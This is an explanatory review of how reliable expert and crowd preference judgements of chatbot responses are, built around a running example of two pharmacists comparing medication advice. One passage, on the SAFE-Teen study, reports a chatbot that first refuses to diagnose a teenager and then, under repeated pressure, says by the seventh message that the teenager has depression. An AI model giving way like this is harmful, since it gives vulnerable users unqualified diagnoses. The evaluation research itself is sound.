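# Reliability of expert preference judgements of chatbot responses

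## What experts are asked to judge and what makes a judgement reliable

An expert preference judgement is a trained professional's decision about which of two chatbot responses is better. A chatbot here is a program built on a large language model, which learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. The professional may be a pharmacist, doctor, lawyer or scientist, and the responses fall within that person's field. Some studies instead ask the expert to rate a single response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. Companies and researchers use hundreds or thousands of these judgements to decide which chatbot to offer patients or clients. Mistaken judgements can lead to poor decisions, and experts can make mistakes even when they are competent and careful.

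### Two pharmacists, two chatbots

Suppose a hospital wants to offer its patients a chatbot for questions about medicines and has two candidates, A and B. It gathers 100 conversations in which a user asks about a medicine, and has each chatbot respond to the user's last message. Two pharmacists, working separately, read every conversation with the two responses side by side. For each conversation, each pharmacist judges whether A's response is better, B's is better, or the two are tied. The hospital then has 200 verdicts, two per conversation.

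In one conversation, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Chatbot A tells him in two sentences not to, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol. Chatbot B writes four paragraphs covering the bleeding risk, some exercises for the knee, and a warning that regular paracetamol can also strengthen the effect of warfarin, so he should tell the clinic that tests his blood. Asked which response is better, Pharmacist 1 picks A, because a worried patient will read and follow two sentences. Pharmacist 2 picks B, because of the warning about paracetamol. Neither has made a mistake, because they interpreted "better" in slightly different ways.

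*PACE-RAG* (2026) studied a system that recommends drugs from patient records. Three medical experts compared unlabelled responses on 30 cases per comparison. For each case, they chose one response or a tie separately for accuracy, safety, faithfulness to the record, reasoning, usefulness and overall preference.

Experts such as pharmacists are needed because a user usually cannot tell whether a claim about paracetamol, for example, is true. Users can tell whether a response is friendly or easy to follow, and may judge those qualities better than experts. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians sort AI-written medical answers by accuracy, then showed them to members of the public alongside doctors' answers. The public found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' own, and was inclined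 to act on them. A similar gap appears outside medicine. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the typical scores that paid online workers gave to article summaries were almost unrelated to expert scores for coherence or relevance.

The hospital wants its 200 verdicts to help it choose between two systems, which is the simplest use. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' choices to rank twelve models. Developers also use preferences as training data to make a model write more responses like the preferred ones, so any habits the experts share pass into the model.

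The remaining common use of expert judgements is to check an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses in place of a human. An LLM judge can grade thousands of responses cheaply, but someone first has to check that its verdicts resemble those of experts. This check uses the experts' answers as an answer key, which is not always justified. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts independently annotated the same conversations and sometimes disagreed for good reasons. The study therefore compared how closely the model matched the experts with how closely the experts matched one another, rather than treating the experts' labels as the truth.

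### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which judgements would be the same if repeated, whether by the same pharmacists a month later or by others with the same training. Validity is whether the judgements capture the quality the study set out to measure. If a hospital wants the chatbot that is less likely to harm patients, a valid preference is based on the risk of harm rather than, for example, writing style.

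Researchers can't rerun a study indefinitely to observe its reliability, so they infer it from smaller checks. One is agreement, which is how far different raters (anyone who gives judgements in a study, expert or not) give the same judgement on the same material. Another is self-consistency, which is how far one rater gives the same judgement when shown the same material again. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, uses the terms replicability and stability for much the same ideas.

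Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that if people who sort material into categories produce consistently similar results, they probably understand the instructions similarly and can be expected to keep doing so. They add that how much agreement is enough depends on the purpose of the study. A hospital choosing between two acceptable chatbots can accept less agreement than a laboratory building an answer key.

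Two raters can each be self-consistent and still disagree with each other, and their judgements can be invalid even when agreement and self-consistency are both high. Suppose that around the fortieth conversation, both pharmacists slip into picking the longer response. They will agree on nearly everything and would give the same answers next month, but the hospital will have measured length. The agreement figures would not reveal this, because a shared habit produces the same numbers as a shared insight. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had a similar habit. They took dense answers with many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors because of the density. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) makes a related point about wording, which is that raters can agree closely on a question without having read it as the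 researcher intended.

Suppose that Pharmacist 1 sees the warfarin conversation again a week later and picks B. If she often changes her mind like this, she cannot agree consistently with anyone, even a colleague who always makes the same choice. Krippendorff concludes that a measure of disagreement between people also includes each person's own inconsistency. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that two experts hold different opinions, because one of them may be inconsistent.

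Both pharmacists could also be consistent and still disagree with each other, if one always puts brevity first and the other always puts completeness first. Showing them the conversations again would not reveal the problem, which would appear only when the hospital hired a different pair and got a different winner.

So a study needs validity as well as reliability. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the standard position in the theory of testing, that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, also warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid.

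Reliability also depends on the question and on who answers it, so experts who agree on one question may not agree on another. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of medication advice, three evaluators with different levels of experience agreed almost perfectly on whether a physician's or a chatbot's answer was better. They agreed far less on which answers contained wrong information. Readers may miss a difference like this if a study reports only one agreement figure for its experts.

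### Level, pattern and occasion

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues call unwanted variation in professional judgement "noise". *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies their scheme to doctors. The scheme fits the pharmacists well.

Level variation occurs when one rater is consistently stricter or more lenient than another. If the pharmacists were scoring responses from 1 to 5, Pharmacist 1 might give every response one point less than Pharmacist 2. They would never give the same score, but they would always put A and B in the same order. A direct comparison removes most of this variation, because Pharmacist 1's strictness applies equally to both responses. The pharmacists may still differ in how readily they call a tie.

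Pattern variation occurs when a rater reacts differently from other raters to particular cases. Dlugos and colleagues imagine a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, because he once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer. He may order angiograms as often on average as his colleagues do, but he treats farmers differently. Similarly, Pharmacist 2 might give great weight to any warning about warfarin after years in a clinic for patients who take it, but judge questions about hay fever or antibiotics exactly as Pharmacist 1 does.

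Occasion variation is the difference between judgements that the same rater makes of the same case on different days or at different hours. The doctor in the example is running late at the end of his clinic when he tells a patient with chest pain that it is probably a strained muscle, and he might have judged the same patient differently earlier in the day. A pharmacist judging her ninetieth conversation after a night shift might also judge it differently when rested.

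Kahneman and colleagues count occasion variation as part of pattern variation, since both show up as a rater's unusual reaction to a single case. Study designers do better to separate them, because they need different remedies. An analyst can correct for general strictness by comparing each score with that rater's own average. A stable reaction to warfarin questions may require discussing what the criteria mean or recruiting more pharmacists, while tiredness requires shorter sessions. But telling a stable reaction from a passing one requires showing the same rater the same case twice, and many studies don't. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used a large collection of physicians' verdicts on AI health answers to estimate how much physicians differed in general leniency. It could not separate pattern from occasion variation in the remaining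 differences, because the collection held only one verdict per physician on each case.

Calling the variation "noise" also assumes that it contains no useful information. When one pharmacist values brevity and the other completeness, and patients differ in which they need, the hospital can learn something about its patients from the variation. Averaging the judgements would lose that information.

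### One conversation or the whole chatbot

An item-level conclusion is about a single response or pair of responses, such as that B's answer about warfarin is better than A's. A system-level conclusion is about the chatbots overall, such as that A is the better chatbot over the 100 conversations. The same verdicts can support one of these conclusions without supporting the other.

Two pharmacists can prefer the same chatbot by the same margin and still disagree about most of the conversations. If each prefers A in 60 conversations and B in 40, with no ties, they may both prefer A in as few as 20 conversations and disagree about the other 80. They can also recommend different chatbots after agreeing on almost every conversation. If one prefers A by 51 to 49 and the other prefers B by 51 to 49, they may have agreed on 98 of the 100 conversations.

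In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) had students, paid online workers and chatbot developers judge the same four chatbots. The developers' judgements of single conversations were among the closest to those of the other groups, but their estimates of how much the chatbots differed were often the furthest from everyone else's, possibly because they gave more extreme scores when they disagreed.

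Combining many verdicts helps because random errors, such as those caused by tiredness, favour A about as often as B and tend to cancel out. A shared preference for long answers pushes every verdict in the same direction, so a larger study only makes the wrong result look more certain. Which level matters depends on the purpose. The hospital choosing a chatbot needs the system-level answer, while a laboratory testing whether its LLM judge can spot one dangerous response needs reliable verdicts on single items.

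### From crowd workers to professionals

The methods come from research on dialogue systems, the older name for programs that converse. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) describes how developers first invited people into a laboratory to complete a task with the system and fill in a questionnaire. Field trials tested the systems with real users, such as people who called a Pittsburgh bus information line in the evening. Developers then turned to crowdsourcing, in which online platforms supply large numbers of paid workers.

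Most researchers asked these workers for scores, but the scales varied. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, surveyed 20 papers and found nine that scored fluency, using four different scales, the shortest from 0 to 2 and the longest from 1 to 10. In four of the 20 papers, workers picked the best of several responses, either as well as scoring them or instead. Earlier side-by-side comparisons usually covered a single response at a time, which cannot reveal a chatbot that repeats itself. Li and colleagues (2019) had workers compare two whole conversations. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, later compared five ways of using crowd workers and found that the best choice depended on which chatbots were being compared.

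In this literature, "expert" meant someone who knew about chatbots. Finch and Choi's expert was one of the two authors, with more than three years of research on dialogue systems, and Smith and colleagues give a group of researchers at one institution as their example. According to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), such experts usually agreed with one another more than crowd workers did but were harder to recruit. Knowing about chatbots was a reasonable qualification for judging small talk, but it doesn't help someone judge an answer about warfarin.

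When chatbots began answering medical questions, researchers asked people who could check the content to judge the answers. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a public internet forum, each with a physician's reply, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three licensed health professionals judged each pair without being told which reply came from ChatGPT. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot's replies were also longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52, and the overall preference does not show how much of the margin was due to length.

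By 2026, clinicians could compare chatbot responses on an ongoing basis through Wu and colleagues' platform, which was modelled on Chatbot Arena, a public site where anyone may vote. Clinicians type in their own questions, see responses from two randomly chosen models, and pick one, call a tie or reject both. The platform had gathered 1,571 preferences from 357 clinicians by November 2025.

Chatbot responses in both law and science need professional evaluators, because a client cannot easily tell whether a cited case supports the argument, and a general reader cannot tell whether a research summary has missed the decisive experiment. In science, researchers are already studying how much expertise is enough. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared an LLM judge with researchers at two depths of expertise as they assessed AI-written research reports. The LLM judge agreed more closely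 with the "near-experts" than with the "deep experts". When the deep experts disagreed with it, they tended to regard the difference as a matter of opinion.

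## Choosing between comparing two responses and rating one

The hospital asked its pharmacists which of two responses was better. It could instead have asked them to score each response on its own, or to check each one against a list of requirements. From the comparison alone, the hospital cannot tell whether the pharmacists thought the better response was good.

Researchers often recommend comparison because they expect people to be more consistent when comparing two things than when scoring one. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. Recent studies with experts only partly support this expectation.

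### The forms a judgement can take

To give a rating, the pharmacist reads A's answer about warfarin and scores it, say, 4 out of 5 without seeing B's answer. The hospital can then average each chatbot's scores and see whether both chatbots are poor. But it can't easily tell whether one pharmacist's 4 means the same as another's. Raters may also give mostly scores near one end of the scale, which hides differences between responses.

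Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, found that ratings were heavily crowded at the top of the scale in 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and a chatbot. The customers gave 44% of the conversations the top score of 5. An expert on chatbots rated 50 of these conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

Pairwise comparison, which the hospital used, removes most of the effect of raters' strictness, but it doesn't record how good either response was. Suppose A tells the man on warfarin that he can take ibuprofen for as long as he likes, and B tells him to take it for no more than a week. Both responses are unsafe, because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, but the hospital's records would show only that B won.

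Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected both comparisons and ratings from at least 736 clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer*. The ratings ran from -2 to +2, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content. On questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% of the responses failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A clinician who compares two responses from that set is probably choosing between two failures, and the comparison still records one of them as the better response.

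A "both bad" option partly solves the problem. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three annotators judge 100 pairs of step-by-step reasoning using four options: the first is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or both are equally bad. Each annotator chose "equally bad" for between 18 and 30 pairs. An ordinary tie option would have mixed these pairs with the 18 to 23 that each annotator called equally good.

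The annotators still agreed with each other when they had the extra option. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.67 and 0.77 for each pair of annotators. Pharmacists might find the four options harder to apply, because advice is often harder to check than a chain of reasoning.

If the hospital had more than two candidates, the pharmacist could rank all the responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise verdicts, and she needs to read each response only once. But a ranking does not show how much better one response is than the next. The first two may be almost identical while the third is dangerous. A ranking also forces her verdicts into a single order, even if she would have contradicted herself when comparing the responses in pairs.

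Best-worst choice is a shorter version in which the pharmacist names only the best and the worst response in a set. With three responses, these two choices give a full ranking. With four, they settle five of the six pairs and leave only the order of the middle two unknown. With six, they settle only nine of the 15 pairs.

In magnitude estimation, the researcher gives a reference response a fixed value, such as 100, and the pharmacist gives every other response a number relative to it. A response she considers twice as good gets 200. She can make finer distinctions than on a five-point scale, and there is no maximum score. However, the numbers mean little without the reference, and it is unclear what "twice as good" means for advice about warfarin.

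The remaining form is a list of yes/no items, such as whether the response advises against ibuprofen or mentions bleeding. The answers show a developer exactly what is missing, but they cover only what whoever wrote the list thought of. If the list had no item about paracetamol, B would get no credit for the warning that decided Pharmacist 2's choice. If the hospital just adds up the items, a missing bleeding warning counts no more than a missing knee exercise. Some studies add a middle answer. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which evaluated healthcare chatbots, used "yes", "somewhat" and "no" for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and also collected pairwise comparisons.

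### One response or a whole conversation

The pharmacists in the example judge only each chatbot's response to the user's last message, so they would not discover that a chatbot forgets about the warfarin five messages later. For that, they would have to judge whole conversations, which take longer to read and are harder to compare. Two conversations that start with the same question soon diverge, because the user replies to different things. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (Heo, Jin and Jo, 2026) limited this divergence by starting both conversations from the same problem and fixing each at ten turns. Three graduate students in clinical psychology then compared the conversations, although they were judging simulated help-seekers rather than the chatbot.

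The most detailed test of turn-level against conversation-level judging is a 2022 study by Smith and colleagues, which used crowd workers. It compared the main version of the chatbot BlenderBot with three variants. One had no minimum response length, one was a much smaller model, and one lacked the final training on conversations. The table shows how often the main version won on the question of which chatbot workers would prefer to talk to. For the two rating methods, the researchers drew ratings at random and counted how often the main version scored higher.

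| Method | Against the variant with no minimum length | Against the smaller model | Against the variant without conversational training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Comparison of whole conversations with a person | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Comparison of whole conversations of each chatbot with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rating at each turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rating of the whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

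Smith and colleagues expected the main version to be better, so they read a higher percentage as a sign of a more sensitive method. Comparing responses at each turn was best at distinguishing the main version from the variant without conversational training, whose replies often made little sense in context. They suggest that such replies are obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss when reading a transcript. No method clearly separated the larger model from the smaller one.

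The first column is more worrying. These two versions differed only in whether the chatbot had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per response. The comparisons strongly favoured the longer responses, while the ratings barely did. The researchers think the side-by-side display made the difference in length more obvious. If longer responses are no better for the user, the comparisons were more sensitive to an irrelevant difference. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that distracting features also swayed LLM judges' comparisons more easily than their scores.

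When workers rated whole conversations, their scores for the later turns predicted their final score better than their scores for the early turns did, probably because they remembered the later turns best. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in its second message and is pleasant for the next ten could therefore get a better score than it deserves.

### One overall preference or one for each criterion

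An expert giving an overall preference decides how much each quality matters. This is useful when the hospital wants a professional's complete judgement, but the preference does not show which quality decided it. If the hospital had asked about each quality separately, both pharmacists might have said that A's warfarin answer was clearer and B's was more complete.

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians compared two responses to each of 100 patient questions on six criteria, including safety, empathy and respect for the patient's autonomy, and then gave an overall preference.

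Elhassan and colleagues checked how closely overall preference follows safety in 5,168 comparisons where the same clinician picked the preferred response and rated both on separate criteria. The preferred response scored no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness in 46% of comparisons, and no higher for accuracy in 39%. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

The preferred response scored lower for harmlessness in only 4% of comparisons, so in most of the 46% the two scores were equal. The two responses may have been equally safe, in which case the clinician would reasonably choose on other grounds. But they may also have been equally dangerous, and the preference alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

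Separate criteria can also show which qualities experts disagree about. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support items on three criteria. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much the response soothed the user and 0.69 for how much it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user's view. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few items (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

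Judging six criteria as well as overall preference is more work, since each expert must give 700 verdicts for 100 conversations. The extra verdicts may also add less information than they seem to. When Smith and colleagues asked different workers which response they preferred, which sounded more human and which was more interesting, the win rates were similar for all three questions. The researchers could not tell whether the workers had treated the questions as one or whether the better chatbot was better in every way. In the rating task, where all three questions appeared on the same screen, scores for interestingness were lower than for the other two. Seeing the questions together may have helped the workers distinguish between them.

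### Ties and strength of preference

If the hospital forbids ties, a pharmacist who sees no difference between two responses has to guess. Steen and Markert (2021) showed the effect in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, where crowd workers judged five summaries of each of 100 news articles. Some workers scored each summary from 1 to 7, and others ranked the five without ties. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

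Workers agreed more on coherence when ranking summaries than when rating them (0.43 against 0.22), but less on repetition (0.18 against 0.27). Most of the summaries contained no repetition, so the workers had to rank equally good summaries arbitrarily. Both methods still gave stable average results for each summarising program over the whole set, because the arbitrary choices largely cancelled out.

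Pairs of answers that are close in quality are common in health advice. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) had people choose between two answers to each of 120 health queries, without allowing ties. Four LLM judges scored the same answers, and each judge gave both answers the same total for 17 to 46 of the queries. The researchers then had to ask those judges for a forced choice as well.

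Allowing ties means raters don't have to guess, but it also lets a tired rater avoid a difficult decision. Ties also change the agreement figures. Some researchers collect ties and then remove them, as Liang and colleagues did with every pair their experts marked "cannot tell". Removing ties gives a cleaner set of examples for testing an automated grader, but a grader that does well on that set may do worse on the close pairs it will have to grade in use.

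A study can also record how strong a preference is, either on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "about the same" to "B is much better", or by asking which response is better and then by how much. The analyst then has to decide how many slight preferences equal one strong preference. Differences in strictness between experts also become a problem again, because one pharmacist's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

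### Is comparison more reliable?

The main argument for comparison is its strictness, and an early experiment with crowd workers shows how much difference that makes. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, had four groups of 40 workers judge the readability and coherence of responses in 50 conversations. One group rated the responses from 1 to 6. Another ranked them, a method the researchers called best-worst scaling. The other two groups used magnitude estimation, one with a fixed reference value of 100 and the other with a value computed for each reference response.

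The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between responses rather than differences between raters or error. They calculated one version that treats a difference in raters' strictness as disagreement and another that ignores it.

| | Rating | Ranking | Magnitude, reference of 100 | Magnitude, computed reference |
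|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, strictness counted | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Readability, strictness ignored | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Coherence, strictness counted | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Coherence, strictness ignored | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Ranking is more reliable than rating only when the calculation counts differences in how strict the raters are. When it ignores those differences, the two methods are equally reliable for readability, and rating is slightly more reliable for coherence. Adjusting each rater's scores to the same average could therefore have given much the same benefit as ranking.

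Magnitude estimation with a reference of 100 scored highest, at 0.95, but Santhanam and Shaikh mark this result as not statistically significant. Workers using this method also gave very similar scores for readability and coherence (a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 for the rating scale). They may have stayed close to 100 instead of judging the two qualities separately.

These figures probably all describe a group's average rather than a single worker. When the researchers split the ranking group into slower and faster workers, the 0.75 for readability fell to 0.62 and 0.65. The figures for two pharmacists should be lower still.

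Among studies with experts, the strongest support for comparison comes from art. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. The specialists rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the rankings derived from comparisons and 0.697 for those derived from ratings. The specialists made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the numbers.

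Translations are closer to chatbot responses than paintings are, since a painting takes seconds to look at and two long answers about warfarin take minutes to read. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations of similar quality in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways.

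Simply choosing the better of two translations hardly improved agreement. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Marking errors side by side raised it to 0.251 and 0.359, so most of the benefit came from looking for specific errors with both translations in view. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, the translators marked it the same way in 27% of cases when they saw one translation at a time and 67% when they saw both. The translators did the one-at-a-time marking a year earlier, so part of the improvement could have another cause.

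The difference in quality between the responses may matter more than the form of the question. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight non-experts to judge how well captions described images. Their ratings, converted into preferences, gave an average kappa of 0.69. Comparisons gave 0.85 when the two items were on average 2.6 points apart on a five-point scale, and 0.78 when they were 1.2 points apart. Each task had only ten questions, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a researcher can raise agreement by choosing pairs that are easy to tell apart.

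Comparisons of chatbot conversations can produce high agreement. In the study by Liang and colleagues, two chatbot researchers compared 400 pairs of conversations and judged which conversation in each pair would make a user more likely to come back. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.83. But they did not also rate the conversations, so we cannot tell whether they agreed because they were making comparisons. Their choices conflicted with the customers' own ratings in about a third of the pairs, which could be due to the form of the question or the difference between researchers and customers.

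Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) removed that ambiguity in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* by having the same people judge the same chatbot responses in both ways. The raters were 33 graduate students in computer science, not experts in the subjects of the conversations. Two students judged each of 720 pairs of responses. They rated every response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response in each pair and recorded how strongly they preferred it.

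Neither rating nor comparing responses was clearly more reliable. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. When the researchers considered only which response each student favoured, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. The items with the worst disagreements in the ratings were mostly different from those in the comparisons. A student's comparison matched the order of their own ratings only 60% of the time, counting a tie in one and a preference in the other as a mismatch. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a study with clear criteria might find a closer match.

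Comparing two responses makes sense when raters differ in strictness and the responses differ visibly. It helps much less when the responses are similar, and if the display makes length obvious, raters can agree because they are judging length.

### Which form suits which purpose

The hospital should ask pharmacists to compare the two responses, with ties allowed, and also to judge each response separately, for example on whether following the advice could harm the patient. The comparison alone would be enough if the hospital already knew that both chatbots were safe, but it doesn't. For 100 conversations, each pharmacist would give 100 preferences and 200 answers about safety. The hospital could then reject a chatbot that wins most of the comparisons but gives dangerous advice too often.

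Deciding whether a single chatbot is fit for use with patients requires ratings or yes/no items, with a written description of what earns each score, because a chatbot could win every comparison with another chatbot and still be unfit.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of chatbots, from six pairs for four chatbots to 66 for twelve. To reduce the work, experts can rank several responses at once or compare only some of the pairs. Zhao and colleagues used comparisons of half the possible pairs to put the paintings in order, then placed that order on a scale from 1 to 5 using the paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on most closely. A laboratory could do the same with chatbot responses if it needed both a fine ranking and a meaningful score.

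A developer who wants to know what to fix should have experts mark errors, preferably with two responses side by side. This takes more time than choosing the better response. For machine translation, Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking the errors in one translation at a time, and the two methods ranked the systems in almost the same order.

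Experts checking an LLM judge should answer in the same format as the judge. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, people compared pairs of answers, while the LLM judges mostly scored answers one at a time. The study could therefore measure only how well the judges' scores reproduced human preferences. Some of the mismatch may have come from the difference in format rather than from the judges, since the students tested by Dsouza and Kovatchev often gave inconsistent verdicts when the format of the question changed.

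## What the judging screen must show and what it must hide

The two pharmacists can judge only what appears on their screens. If the hospital leaves out the message in which the man mentions warfarin, both may approve of a response that recommends ibuprofen, and their agreement will make the judgements look reliable. If it shows them which company made each chatbot, they may judge the company instead of the response. The hospital has to decide whether each piece of information helps a pharmacist judge or misleads her. Formatting is the hardest to classify because it can do both.

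### The conversation before the response

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how much of a conversation raters need to see. They chose responses from 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Three crowd workers judged whether each response was relevant to the request, and three judged how useful it was. Depending on the condition, the workers saw none, some or all of the earlier conversation, or a short substitute for it. The workers judging usefulness also saw the user's next message in every condition. The table gives the agreement between workers as Cohen's kappa.

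| What the workers saw before the response | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier messages | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's first request, in the user's words | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4, a language model | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation. Those who saw none of it also gave more favourable labels, probably because they saw nothing that counted against the response. Similarly, a pharmacist would consider ibuprofen reasonable advice for a sore knee if the screen didn't show her that the patient takes warfarin.

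Workers agreed less about usefulness when they saw the full history. Siro and colleagues attribute this to cases such as one in which a recommender repeats an earlier suggestion and the user then says they will watch the film. Workers with the full history could see both the repetition and the user's satisfaction, and had to decide which mattered more. This drop in agreement does not justify hiding the history, because workers who saw none of it agreed fairly well with each other but gave the same usefulness labels as workers who saw all of it for only 15% of the responses.

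Agreement was highest when workers saw only the user's first request. That may not be enough for other long conversations, because the film seekers usually wanted the same thing throughout, whereas a patient may first mention warfarin in the fifth message. Siro and colleagues also caution that these workers may have agreed on labels that were not the most accurate. GPT-4's summaries did worse, and workers complained that the summaries failed to convey the user's emotions. All these figures are rough because the study used only 40 conversations.

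The hospital can show the whole conversation and repeat the user's main request, word for word, just above the two responses. The film conversations were about 150 words each, which takes less than a minute to read. Conversations about medicines may be longer, but the hospital should allow time to read them rather than shorten them.

Full conversations matter even more when the pharmacist is judging a chatbot's behaviour over several turns. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, repeating each scenario with the teenager reacting in different ways. In one scenario, a chatbot refused to make a diagnosis and held to that when the teenager accepted the refusal, but when the teenager kept asking, it said by the seventh message that the teenager had depression. A clinician who saw only the refusal would have passed the chatbot.

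### Who is asking and what they need

Even a complete conversation may reveal little about the user. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 questions from five collections used to test chatbots. The model labelled 18% as missing essential information and 76% as open to several kinds of detailed answer. For example, whether coffee is good for you depends on whether you have high blood pressure.

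The researchers then added invented context to such questions, as follow-up questions with answers ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes."). Online workers compared responses from three pairs of chatbots under three conditions. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the workers had the context; in the second, only the workers had it; in the third, both did. Three workers judged each of 100 examples per pair and condition, which gave 2,700 judgements. The researchers measured agreement as the average share of the three workers who gave the most common verdict, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%.

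| Chatbots compared | No context | Context for workers only | Context for workers and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% | 74% | 74% |

Agreement rose in every row, but only the rise from 66% to 75% was statistically significant. The context may not explain the whole increase, because workers who had it also had to check both responses against each item of context before giving a preference. This checklist alone could have brought their verdicts closer together.

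Context also changed the reasons the workers gave for their choices. They cited style, tone or length less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and relevance and correctness more often. When they compared Claude with Llama, ties rose from 4% without context to 18% with it. Some of the preferences given without context were probably based on differences that did not matter to the user.

With no context, workers preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. Giving the context only to the workers barely changed the result (51% to 41%), but when both chatbots had it too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. The hospital should therefore give the pharmacists and the chatbots the same description of the user. If only the pharmacists know that the man has weak kidneys, they will mark down both chatbots for overlooking a fact that neither was given. The exception is a study of whether chatbots ask for missing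 information, where the screen should show which facts the chatbots did not have.

Malaviya and colleagues used online workers and general questions, so the added context might help pharmacists more or less than it helped those workers. But physicians seem to need it too, since Borgohain and Mariathas link missing context to disagreement in their set of physicians' verdicts.

In the 2023 comparison of doctors' and ChatGPT's answers by Ayers and colleagues, the professionals who judged the answers had only a forum post to check them against. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* collects comments on the study for journalists. In it, Martyn Thomas, a professor of information technology, pointed out that neither the doctors nor ChatGPT had the patient's medical history. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence, replied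 in effect that this made the comparison fair, because both sides worked under the same conditions. It was fair to both sides, but a judge who does not know the patient's history often cannot tell whether "see a doctor today" is sensible or alarmist.

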